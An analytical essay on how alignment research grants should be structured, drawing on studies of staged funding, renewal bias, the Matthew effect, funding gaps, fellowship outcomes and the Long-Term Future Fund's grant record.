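A funder that doubts its own judgement can renew a larger share of its grants. Starting sixteen people and renewing seven also costs $1.2 million. At a correlation of 0.23, this funds about 1.1 strong people for the full 18 months, compared with 1.0 under the original Plan B. At a correlation of 0.1, it funds about 0.9 instead of 0.7.

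The comparison so far leaves out the first six months of work by strong people whom the funder then drops. If every month of strong work is equally valuable, Plan A funds 18 such months. Plan B funds 12 before the cut and 24p after it, for a total of 18 when p is one in four. A funder that chose renewals at random would do as well as under Plan A, and any useful signal would make Plan B better. The choice between the plans therefore depends heavily on whether a project produces value steadily or only near the end.

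Time lost to starting up and applying for renewal favours Plan A. If each newcomer loses two months getting up to speed, and each applicant for renewal loses another month to the application, Plan A yields 16 productive months of strong work and Plan B yields 6 + 24p, so p has to exceed 42 per cent for Plan B to do better. The application may take longer than a month. In Howell's interviews, founders and investors said that applying for one of the American awards could occupy one or two employees full time for two months.

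Strong applicants may also avoid Plan B. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that people are less likely to leave a job for $100,000 that may stop after six months than for millions. People with good jobs have the most to lose. If the possible cut-off deterred half the strong applicants, only one of the twenty starters would be strong, and Plan B would do no better than Plan A even with perfect signals.

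### How good early signals are

Nobody seems to have measured how well six months of alignment work predicts later success. In related settings, early assessments have mostly predicted later results poorly. At one successful venture capital firm, the correlation between partners' ratings when they first invested and a startup's eventual performance was 0.1. Howell found that, after controlling for which firms had won, officials' rankings did not predict which firms would patent. At MATS, reviewers' scores for research plans had almost no correlation with the number of papers fellows later published.

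These are judgements of plans and people, and six months of work should reveal more. The outcome measures are also noisy, which makes every correlation look lower than it is. But the Hughes investigators, whose awards protected them from early failure, pulled ahead of comparable scientists only after four or five years.

Renewal decisions can also be biased against particular kinds of work. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 funding periods of standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2015, of which NIH renewed 45 per cent. They used the papers from each period to measure risk in four ways, then compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth, adjusting for the scientist's age, record and institution, among other things.

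| Sign of risk | How Azoulay and Greenblatt measured it | Fall in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme results | Citation gap between the period's most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 |
| Disruption | Disruption index of the period's most disruptive paper | 11.1 |
| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs new to the scientist in the past five years | 6.9 |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs missing from other funded proposals in the same review group | 4.0 |

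The penalty was larger for scientists on their first standard grant and for those within ten years of finishing their training. Members of the National Academy of Sciences, the American honorary society, seemed to face a smaller penalty, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate. Scientists who changed topic had lower renewal rates even when their original proposal had announced the change and the reviewers had approved it.

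These are associations, and some of the penalty may be deserved. The paper's current summary defines risk as a choice made before the work starts, but all four measures come from papers published afterwards. A large gap between a scientist's best and worst papers might reflect either ambition or carelessness. Azoulay and Greenblatt can't see which scientists chose not to apply for renewal, although they think most did.

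They suspect that the penalty is too large, because riskier grants that won renewal went on to produce papers that patents cited more often, as would happen if risky work faced a higher bar. But the comparison covers all renewed grants, not just those close to the bar, and for extreme results the pattern reversed after they controlled for the first period's output. The sharper penalty for newcomers is stronger evidence that the penalty is too large, because reviewers know least about people without a record and so have the most to learn from renewing their grants. Most early-stage alignment researchers have even less of a record than a scientist on a first NIH grant.

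### Bias against novelty in first decisions

NIH grants whose papers used recently coined combinations of keywords had higher renewal rates. Risk lowered renewal rates by about the same amount. A scientist can score well on the keyword measure by joining a fashionable new topic, without taking much risk.

First funding decisions seem to favour novelty less. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews studies of funders in the United States and Europe, most of which found a penalty for novel proposals or for people with a history of novel work. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after the panels met, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to win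 than conventional ones with the same scores. The average success rate was 21.4 per cent.

The European Research Council, which the EU created in 2007 to fund risky and ambitious research, also favoured applicants with less novel records. The penalty for novelty was larger for early-career applicants, except those at leading institutions. Early-career applicants who failed then cut back on their most novel work, probably to prepare a safer proposal for the next attempt. Researchers in a staged scheme could make the same adjustment from the start, because they know a renewal decision is coming.

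Part of the trouble may be how funders combine reviewers' opinions. According to *Choose Your Moments*, a study of how biomedical scientists weigh conflicting reviews, agencies usually average the scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. Some funders now give each panel member a "golden ticket" to fund one proposal whatever the others think. Franzoni and Veugelers report that golden tickets help novel proposals in simulations, but their effect in real funding rounds is still unclear. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, finds that researchers have hardly studied how to turn individual evaluations into decisions.

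### What six months can reveal

Franzoni and Veugelers think staging suits research that can start small, run quick tests and set clear milestones. They consider such research the exception in the natural sciences, where many projects need expensive equipment and a lot of work before they produce results. Many alignment experiments meet these conditions. A researcher testing whether one AI model can catch another misbehaving can get a first result within weeks with existing models. After six months, a reviewer can rerun the code, try it on a different model and check whether the researcher reported failed attempts.

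Six months of theoretical work may produce a definition, a few special cases and a list of failed approaches. Both strong and weak theorists could submit work like this. A specialist could probably tell them apart by asking why each approach failed, but few people can do this well. A finished proof is easier to check but often comes much later.

A funder that compares experimentalists and theorists by visible results will mostly renew experimentalists. Suppose ten of the twenty people in Plan B are experimentalists and ten are theorists, with one strong person in each group. Within six months, a strong experimentalist has an 80 per cent chance of a clear result and a weak one has a 30 per cent chance. For theorists, the chances are 20 and 10 per cent. If the funder has five renewals to give, offers them first to people with clear results and fills any remaining places by lot, the strong experimentalist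 has about a 75 per cent chance of renewal. The strong theorist has about a 22 per cent chance, slightly below the 25 per cent that a purely random draw would give.

In total, Plan B then does about as well as Plan A, with just under one strong person funded for the full 18 months, but about three-quarters of the benefit goes to experimental work, compared with half under Plan A. The funder would have shifted its money towards experiments without deciding that they mattered more, much as venture capital drifts towards industries with cheap early tests.

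A funder could set the length of a first grant by asking each applicant what they expect to know after six months, and what result would make them stop. An applicant with a good answer is suited to a short first grant. One who doesn't expect a result for a year needs a longer grant, if the idea is worth funding. Giving theorists long grants and experimentalists short ones would not always fit the work, because a theorist can sometimes find a fatal counterexample in an afternoon and an experimentalist may need months to build the tools for a first test.

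### Softening the penalty for risk

A funder can judge renewals partly on effort, by asking what the researcher tried, what they learned and how soon they dropped ideas that weren't working. This protects people whose good ideas happened to fail, and Manso's model suggests that such protection encourages exploration. But weak researchers may work as hard as strong ones. If they do, a funder can't tell them apart by effort alone, and Plan B again gives 0.5 strong people a full 18 months. It makes more sense to require honest effort from everyone, then choose among them on the quality of their reasoning.

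Reviewers could also score the chance of success separately from the value of success. Franzoni and Veugelers explain that a single impact score hides the difference between a long shot at an important result and a near-certain minor one. With two scores, a funder could reserve one of its five renewals for the long shot with the highest potential value.

Guaranteed notice would make a refusal easier on the researcher. The Hughes institute tapers off its funding over two years, which a small alignment fund could hardly afford. Two months' pay would cost the fund about $13,300 for each person it doesn't renew. If Plan B still renewed five people, it could then start only sixteen, and it would beat Plan A only if a strong person's chance of renewal exceeded 62.5 per cent, instead of 50. The expense could still be worthwhile if it persuaded more strong people to apply.

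The funder could give the same notice at no extra cost by deciding at the end of month four instead of month six. It would have a third less of the researcher's work to judge, which matters most for slow projects. But a researcher whose renewal was refused would have two paid months to find another grant or a job.

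## Whether funding keeps people in research

Persistence means still doing research in the field some years after a grant. It matters most in a small field, where people who leave are hard to replace. Suppose a newcomer to alignment needs two years of training before doing useful independent work, the funder pays each researcher $80,000 a year during and after training, and a fifth of researchers leave at the end of each year. The average newcomer then stays five years, 3.2 of them after training, so the funder pays $125,000 for each year of work after training. If only a tenth leave each year, the average newcomer stays ten years, 8.1 of them after training, and that figure falls to about $99,000.

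Leaving is not always a loss to the field. Someone who moves from a stipend to a safety team at an AI company still works in the field, and staged funding relies on some weaker researchers leaving. Studies of persistence also define leaving differently. Some measure whether a person applied to the same funder again, and others measure whether the person kept a job or went on publishing.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

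The Dutch research council ranks recent PhDs who apply for its €250,000 Veni grant, then funds everyone above a cutoff and nobody below it. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses this cutoff for a regression discontinuity, comparing applicants in the two ranks just above it with those in the two just below. The "Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the tendency of early recognition to bring more recognition later.

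| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also collected more than twice as much money as the narrow losers from four large Dutch and European competitions. The difference was about €180,000, not counting the Veni grant itself.

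The winners' research does not explain the gap, since their publications and citations showed no jump at the funding line. Winners may have done better in later competitions because the first grant impressed reviewers, or because it gave them time to write stronger proposals. Some of the gap arose because losers applied less often, although they were no more likely to leave academia or the country. Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 44 per cent of narrow winners and 25 per cent of narrow losers succeeded. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, between 15 and 18 per cent of them would have won, depending on the success rate of the extra applications. Lower application rates therefore account for roughly a third to a half of the gap.

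*Early-career setback and future career impact* compares 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. The grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, and the two groups had similar records beforehand. In the year after the decision, the share still active in the NIH system was about 11 percentage points lower among those who had missed. Over ten years, a near miss raised the chance of leaving the system permanently by 12.6 percentage points. Leaving here means never again applying for or receiving an NIH grant, so it includes scientists who moved to company laboratories.

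The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent for the winners. They also had about $290,000 less NIH money each. The study's explanation is that early failure improved the researchers who stayed, by teaching them something or by making them more determined.

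Even if that is right, early rejection did not clearly help the near misses as a group. If 80 of every 100 winners and 68 of every 100 near misses stay active, and each active researcher writes ten papers, the winners produce about 106 highly cited papers and the near misses about 109. The near misses who stay write highly cited papers at a higher rate, which roughly makes up for the larger number who leave.

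### A larger test of both findings

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) tested both findings on 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders. Three of the funders were Canadian, and the others were the Austrian Science Fund, the Luxembourg National Research Fund and the Wellcome Trust.

The Matthew effect replicated, but it was much smaller than in the Netherlands. Among applicants who won early-career funding, 26 per cent won later funding from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of those who lost. Most of this difference was a selection effect. Among the applicants closest to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, and there was about a 9 per cent chance that the true difference was zero or negative.

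Traag and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate each applicant's quality from review scores and citations, which let them include people far from the funding cutoff. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36 per cent after winning early funding and 29 per cent after being turned down. Early funding did not raise later review scores. The effect on applications held under a range of assumptions and appeared at every funder except one in British Columbia.

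The true effect could be even smaller, because the study follows applicants only within one funder. Somebody who lost in Austria and won a grant in Germany would count as having given up. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found a similar pattern in the United Kingdom. Winners later raised more research income than losers but did no better overall on the academic measures, although women who won gained in citations compared with women who lost.

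If early winners stay ahead mainly because losers stop applying, a funder can cheaply encourage the losers to reapply. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came. According to Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study*, Vincent Traag also wants funders to consider bridge funding, which is short-term money to support researchers until their next application. Canada's national health research funder already gives bridge grants to some highly ranked applicants it can't fund, and Traag and colleagues think this may be why the Matthew effect was weaker there. FNR, the Luxembourg fund, has started giving merit certificates to applicants whose proposals were good enough but whom it could not afford to fund. Similar certificates did not improve the later performance of European firms, but persuading a discouraged researcher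 to try again may be easier. UK AISI could send a similar note to the 41 finalists it turned down in the first round of the Alignment Project.

### How selective exit can look like resilience

Traag and colleagues found that near misses outperformed winners only among people who applied again. Near the funding line, unfunded applicants who applied again after five years had more citations than funded applicants who did. When the comparison also included people who did not apply again, the two groups had almost the same number of citations. With a ten-year interval, the effect did not appear at any funder.

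Selective exit could produce this pattern even if nobody learns from being rejected. In a hypothetical sample of 100 narrow winners and 100 near misses, half of each group are strong researchers, with 20 per cent of their papers highly cited, and half are ordinary, with 10 per cent. The winners leave research for reasons unrelated to ability, such as family or a job offer, while the near misses leave only if their work is going poorly.

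| | Narrow winners | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 strong, 50 ordinary | 50 strong, 50 ordinary |
| People who leave | 15 strong, 15 ordinary | 42 ordinary |
| People who stay | 35 strong, 35 ordinary | 50 strong, 8 ordinary |
| Highly cited share of stayers' papers | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| The same, without the 12 weakest winners | 16.0% | 18.6% |

The near misses who stay look better than the winners, although nobody in the example has improved.

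The American study tried to rule this out by removing the winners with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall until the same share of each group remained. The near misses were still ahead. This test can fail because, as the last row of the table shows, it corrects for the 12 extra people who left the near-miss group but not for the other 30, who were also weaker than average.

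In the American study, the near misses who stayed had similar earlier records to the winners who stayed. This favours the original explanation, since the similarity would be surprising if rejection had mainly driven out weak researchers. However, earlier records can't show whose work went badly after the rejection. Traag and colleagues also found that unfunded applicants who returned tended to have better earlier citation records than funded ones.

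Neither study settles whether rejection helps a promising newcomer, so a funder would be unwise to assume it does. Traag and colleagues had only each person's average citations, while the American study counted highly cited papers, and a setback could affect one measure without much affecting the other. FWF, the Austrian fund, saw a stronger setback effect than most of the other funders but attributes part of it to selection.

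### Gaps and delays

People can also leave because the money comes late. NIH grants often support a whole laboratory, and a renewal can arrive weeks or months after the old grant ends. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, found that laboratories cut spending by about 50 per cent from three months before such an interruption to a year after it, and by more than 90 per cent in the worst month. Most of the cut was in pay. Laboratories with other grants cut less.

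Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed people on the payrolls of NIH-funded laboratories. About 20 per cent of the grants renewed from 2005 to 2018 had a funding interruption of more than 30 days, and half of these lasted longer than 88 days. In laboratories with a single standard NIH grant, an interruption raised the chance that a worker had no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. Roughly half of these people seem to have left the country for good, and they were far less likely to publish. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 per cent less than people in laboratories without an interruption. Doctoral students and postdocs fared worst. In laboratories with several grants, an interruption had no clear effect.

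All the grants in that study were renewed, so selection by reviewers can't explain the damage. The laboratories lost people because the renewal money arrived late. Their heads told Tham and colleagues that a laboratory with only one grant is fragile. An independent alignment researcher with one stipend is in a similar position.

Gillen, Markowitz and colleagues (2023), in *National Institutes of Health Funding Gaps for Principal Investigators*, studied 39,944 researchers and found that gaps in a lead researcher's NIH funding typically lasted two to three years. Researchers with more NIH money had fewer and shorter gaps, but the money may not be the cause, since stronger researchers probably win larger grants and also replace them sooner. Luck also plays a part. In Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding*, a university researcher describes ten failed applications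 in one year and three successes in the next.

A long grant doesn't always prevent gaps in funding, because NIH approves most multi-year projects one year at a time and renewals can be late. Scott and Ross (2026), in *Overdue Grant Renewals at NIH and AHRQ*, report that the number of overdue renewals was still growing in June 2026, a year after they first noticed the problem.

Continuous funding is also linked to what people study. *The influence of grant renewal on research content* (Li and Bai, 2025) matched scientists who renewed their first standard NIH grant with similar scientists who did not. The renewed scientists changed topic less often and worked on a narrower range of subjects, but their research scored higher on a text-based measure of novelty. Secure funding may have let them study one area in more depth. Staying on topic may also have helped them get renewed, because NIH is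 less likely to renew scientists who change topic.

Researchers say that funding makes them cautious. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey in which 78 per cent of scientists said they would change their research if they were free of funders' demands. The question covered every kind of demand, so the result doesn't show how much of the caution comes from short contracts. The difference between tenured and untenured professors in Myers and Tham's survey suggests that job security may matter more than grant length.

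Three months of bridge funding at $80,000 a year would cost an alignment funder about $20,000. If training a replacement takes two years and $160,000, one bridge grant in eight would have to prevent a departure for the grants to pay for themselves through retention alone. The 3-point effect in the NIH study amounts to only about one in 33. But the researcher also works during those three months, and somebody with no employer is more likely to leave during a gap than a postdoc whose university may find other money.

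### What safety fellowships report

Fellowships are the most common source of data on whether people stay in alignment research. MATS reports in its call for summer 2026 fellows that 446 people have gone through the programme in four years, that about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security, and that about 10 per cent have co-founded safety start-ups. The initial programme lasts 12 weeks and provides a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 of computing.

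The 80 per cent figure combines people who finished four years ago with people who finished recently and have had little time to leave, so it is not a rate of persistence over a fixed period. It also depends on who can be found. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person had moved to work on AI capabilities, although MATS later learned of two more. The share of all surveyed alumni still in alignment would be 36 per cent if everyone who didn't reply had left the field, and 90 per cent if they had all stayed.

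*Where do AI safety fellows go* covers nine fellowships and has the same difficulty. It also estimates that around 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety, but describes the figure as a rough indication based partly on subjective judgement. The data come from 647 LinkedIn profiles, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. They include 218 people from MATS, fewer than half of MATS's own count. One reader suggested that people who have left the field are less likely to mention a safety fellowship in their profiles, which would make the estimate too high.

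About 11 per cent of these alumni went on to another fellowship. The figure was 20 per cent at ERA, a research fellowship, and 7 per cent at MATS. Another reader wondered how many return for the stipend rather than the mentoring and would do better with a grant. If many do, some fellowships work as a series of short grants, with a new application and often a new project each time.

Recent MATS alumni seem to rely less on grants than earlier ones did. In the 2025 MATS alumni survey, 33 of 43 respondents from cohorts 4.0 to 6.1 had received funding after the programme, compared with 16 of 63 from cohorts 7.0 to 8.1. The later cohorts had less time to win a grant, and MATS counted a missing answer as no funding. Many of the later alumni may also have gone straight into jobs, since the survey's table shows at least 90 per cent of each later cohort at AI safety organisations. Those figures are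 doubtful because the accompanying text gives a range of 50 to more than 80 per cent for all cohorts.

MATS reports follow-on funding and employment separately, so its figures don't show what happened to the people who got no further grant. Some must have taken safety jobs and never needed one. Others may have applied, been turned down and left the field, and they are the people most likely to ignore a survey.

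### The missing comparison group

None of these fellowships knows what its alumni would have done without it. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes more than 200 fellows and includes 12 testimonials, but has no comparison group. MATS came closest to finding out when, for its retrospective on winter 2023–24, it asked 63 scholars how they might have spent the time without the programme. Scholars could choose several answers; 24 per cent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent a job at a technology company outside alignment. At least some would therefore have entered the field anyway, perhaps more slowly.

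Money may not have been what many fellows needed most. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. More than 70 per cent rated the mentoring as a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, and 82 per cent said the same of their peers. But people can manage without pay more easily for three months than for a year, and the survey did not include those who could not afford to come.

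MATS could build a comparison group from its own applicants. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort, roughly 600 reached the final stage, and about 120 received offers. Mentors ranked the applicants, so MATS could track those who narrowly missed an offer as well as those who narrowly got one. If 80 per cent of fellows and 65 per cent of the runners-up were still in the field after two years, detecting that difference would take about 135 people in each group, slightly more than one cohort. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 290 in each group, or two to three cohorts. Many runners-up would join another fellowship, so the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over the next best option.

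### Living from grant to grant

First-hand accounts show how insecure funding can drive people out of research, but not how often it does. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt to become an alignment researcher. The writer had funding for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020, then had to apply again, and later gave up. The writer calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible. The writer blames nobody else and urges other people to stay in the field.

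One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey had spent years applying for safety jobs that fit their circumstances. They had also tried grants, but wrote that "Working with short term grants is too stressful for me." Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the people they met through MATS had made a great difference. More money would help the first person, but the second also needed colleagues, which a stipend doesn't provide.

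Getting the first grant can be as hard as getting the next. *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher* explains that the writer has to pay for rent and food, and that funders and employers want visible evidence of ability before they pay anyone. People usually produce that evidence by writing up ideas in public, which someone with bills has to do outside working hours. A small first grant would help most at this point, but this is also when funders have the least evidence for deciding whether to make it.

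Some people do well on grants. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, the writer, then 29, expected to make about $90,000 that year and chose their own research questions. Each application took about a day, and decisions usually came within a month. Most university scientists face much harder terms, and the delays that harmed NIH laboratories were far longer than a month. But the independent researcher's terms depend on funders having money and answering quickly, which was not always the case even before some safety grants went on hold in 2023. *My emotional reaction to the current funding situation* recalls people planning how to spend almost unlimited money while the writer, a self-described independent alignment researcher, lived on a canal boat and waited for a first payment.

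Short grants, like staged funding, may discourage people with more to lose. *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* asks whether grants are a realistic option for someone mid-career who wants a stable home for a family. If such people don't apply, short grants select for younger applicants with fewer commitments before anyone has judged their research. Studies that follow only people who accepted a grant would miss the experienced researchers who never applied.

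## What small safety grants have produced

The Long-Term Future Fund probably left the fullest public record of small safety grants. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until the fund closed in August 2026, or about $42,000 each. The fund's *A qualitative case for LTFF* (2024) estimates that $1 million pays for roughly ten years of one person's work. At that rate, $35 million would have paid for about 350 years of work, but some of the money went to biosecurity, forecasting, conferences and local groups, so the fund paid for fewer years of alignment research.

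The fund published far more about who received money than about what they did with it. Outsiders have reported some of the results, and other small-grant programmes have published their own accounts.

### Who received the money, and for how long

The Long-Term Future Fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants in 2020. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263. These figures come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), which Asya Bergal wrote as she was stepping down as the fund's chair. A handful of managers did the work, most of them for three to ten hours a week alongside other jobs.

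*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers January 2022 to April 2023, when the fund made 327 grants worth $12.16 million. The fund accepted 37 per cent of applications, and the median applicant waited 29 days for a reply. Some waited much longer, since Bergal puts the mean wait over the fund's whole history at 54 days. Fifty-two recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly.

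The report lists the amounts of 261 grants. The smallest was $745, to help someone join a training programme, and the largest was $401,537, for an academic group working on AI governance.

| Grant size | Grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 91 | 35% | 4% |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | 100 | 38% | 23% |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | 44 | 17% | 29% |
| $100,000 or more | 26 | 10% | 43% |

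Half of these grants were for less than $20,000, so few of the people the fund supported received an amount near the average of $42,000. The largest tenth of the grants made up more than two-fifths of the money.

About 100 of the listed grants have a stated length. Six months was the most common, followed by a year. Roughly two-thirds were for six months or less, and only six paid for more than a year of work.

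A six-month stipend for one person could range from about $4,500 to $70,000. Managers often aimed for about 70 per cent of what the person would earn in industry in the place where they planned to work, and were more willing to cut a high request than to raise a low one. The size of a stipend therefore depended heavily on the applicant's other job prospects, and comparing the results of large and small stipends would mostly mean comparing experienced engineers with students.

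The managers rarely estimated a grant's expected benefits in numbers. One exception is in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), where Adam Gleave explains a $41,869 grant to a doctoral student who already had a university stipend. Gleave thought that an extra $20,000 a year, for things like office equipment and a cleaner, might free two to eight hours a week for research, which works out at $50 to $200 an hour. For an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, Gleave would have gladly paid $50, weakly favoured paying $100 and leaned against paying $200. Nobody seems to have asked recipients afterwards how many hours they gained.

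EA Funds' *Grants Database* lists 1,591 grants that the organisation's four funds made between 2017 and 2025, and anyone can download it. Users can filter it by fund, date, recipient and size, but not by result.

### The shortage of 2023 and the closure

At the end of 2022 the fund raised its funding bar, because donors had less money for work on long-term risks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Bergal and colleagues calculate that the new bar would have excluded 28 per cent of the grants the fund had made earlier that year. By July 2023 the fund had $993,000 in reserve, about one month's spending. It then paused roughly 40 per cent of the grants that cleared the higher bar, starting with the lowest-ranked.

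Some applicants did not know about this. In the EA Forum comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's (2023) report, a person who had applied in late April wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. Applicants can hardly rely on a short grant for income if the decision takes nearly as long as the grant would last.

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 141 grants worth $5.36 million over the next eleven months. The fund accepted 19 per cent of applications, about half the earlier rate. Its bar for funding was highest around September 2023. Donations, including two dollars from Open Philanthropy for each dollar from small donors, then let the fund lower the bar to roughly its early-2023 level. So two equally good applicants could get different answers if they applied a few months apart.

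The managers eventually closed the fund to concentrate on other work. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains how the remaining $3.7 million will be divided. About $2.8 million goes to existing applicants and other projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several donors coordinate their funding decisions. The other $0.9 million or so is seed money for the Transformative AI Fund.

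The managers thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, so they did not pass on the old name. If that is right, a new funder that copied the fund's grant sizes and lengths would not necessarily get the same results.

### Sempere's review of 23 early grants

The most systematic outside evaluation is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). Sempere chose grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds so that recipients would have had at least two years to produce something. For each grant, Sempere searched Google and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, and judged whether the project had done as well as expected.

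| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, between 11 (48 per cent) and 17 (74 per cent) met or beat expectations, depending on whether the six with very little information all failed or all succeeded. Measured by money, the range is 41 to 76 per cent. Sempere also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest, and counting those as unknown widens the range by number of grants to between 39 and 79 per cent.

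The true share is probably somewhat above the bottom of the range. Sempere at first took a lack of visible output as a sign of failure, but followed up on some of those grants and found that a few had produced unpublished or hard-to-find work.

Sempere published only two of the individual assessments, and neither concerns alignment research. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant above expectations, but noted that the real question was whether the videos produced researchers or donors. The other covers a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. The organiser said the grant had kept the centre open until it could support itself, and Sempere rated the grant as meeting expectations.

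A success rate of this kind is a poor measure of the grants' total value, because it depends on what the fund expected of each one. A fund that paid only for tuition fees and plane tickets would meet its expectations nearly every time. Suppose that 20 of one fund's 23 grants succeed and each is worth one unit, for a total of 20. At a second fund only five of 23 succeed, but one is worth 100 units and the other four are worth one each, for a total of 104. The second fund's success rate is 22 per cent, against 87 per cent for the first, but it has done about five times as much good. Sempere's top category would not show this difference, because it includes everything from a slightly better result than hoped to one a hundred times better.

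Sempere was a little disappointed by the results but thought they might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The review also found that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were much more successful. A funder might therefore favour applicants with a track record, but some of them would probably have carried on without the grant.

### Researchers the fund backed repeatedly

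Alexander Turner received five grants in four years, which grew from a modest supplement to a full salary.

| Year | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Studying when AI designs would seek power | $30,000 |
| 2021 | Formalising how an AI system could avoid side effects | $30,000 |
| 2022 | Supplement to a 12-month fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $31,500 |
| 2023 | Work by a team of five on steering a model's behaviour | $115,411 |
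| 2023 | A year's full-time stipend | $220,000 |

The five grants add up to about $427,000, although the fund had not yet paid the last one when Bergal and colleagues published their report. Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended it, had never been enthusiastic about Turner's topics and had doubts about both the work on power-seeking and shard theory, which tries to explain how rewards during training form a system's values. Yet he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years.

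Habryka reasoned that Turner had found more of interest in these directions than Habryka had thought possible. He argued that work showing a funder to be partly wrong deserves more encouragement than work the funder already assumes is valuable. This is almost the reverse of the pattern at NIH, where scientists who moved away from what reviewers knew had their grants renewed less often. Habryka's approach requires a grantmaker who can judge the quality of research separately from its direction.

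The team grant paid for research on steering vectors, which are patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change what it writes. Habryka thought the idea was obvious and that more people should try it. The fund later gave two researchers, Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, $40,000 to turn the steering work into academic papers with the help of outside writers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the grant produced two preprints, but no conference or journal had published either when they wrote their report.

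The case has weaknesses as evidence for small first grants. Habryka praised the earlier grants while explaining a decision to give Turner more money, so his praise was not an independent evaluation. Turner also had other support, at least during the fellowship, and might have done much of the same work without the fund. Habryka also regretted that the formal academic style of the power-seeking research led people to read more into the theorems than they showed.

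Vanessa Kosoy's grant, one of the few long ones, pays $100,000 over two years. This covers half of Kosoy's stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment nonprofit, pays the other half. The fund had made a similar grant in late 2020. Kosoy uses the mathematics of learning to work out what it would take for an AI system to be aligned. Habryka, who also evaluated this grant, had read little of the work and had not found anyone who could explain it simply. The decision was based on references and on the understanding Kosoy showed in online discussions.

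Bergal names Kosoy among the recipients whose grants look "great" in hindsight, but describes no results beyond those in the fund's own reports, which mention various public blog posts. This was a reasonable way to fund a theorist with a track record, but a funder can learn little from it about how to treat a newcomer, who would have no institute paying half the stipend and fewer people to vouch for them.

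Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith and colleagues wrote a paper using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. It appeared at about the same time as similar work from Anthropic. Linchuan Zhang, a manager at the fund, thought the two together were among the most meaningful safety advances of 2023. A senior safety researcher who read a draft of the report strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's paper contained enough evidence for others to build on and Smith's did not. Zhang found the objection plausible but said settling it would take more technical expertise.

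If the senior researcher is right, most of what the grants achieved was training. Zhang believes that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers whose work on sparse autoencoders the fund had supported. The fund would consider that a success because they stayed in the field, but a count of people still living on grants would leave them out.

The cheapest result in the fund's reports is a benchmark by Joshua Clymer, who received $1,500 for computing. The benchmark tests whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. Clymer found that they often don't, and published the results. It was Clymer's first technical safety project. The grant looks like extraordinary value, but, like the small Japanese grants, it did not cover the researcher's living costs.

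### Organisations that began with a grant

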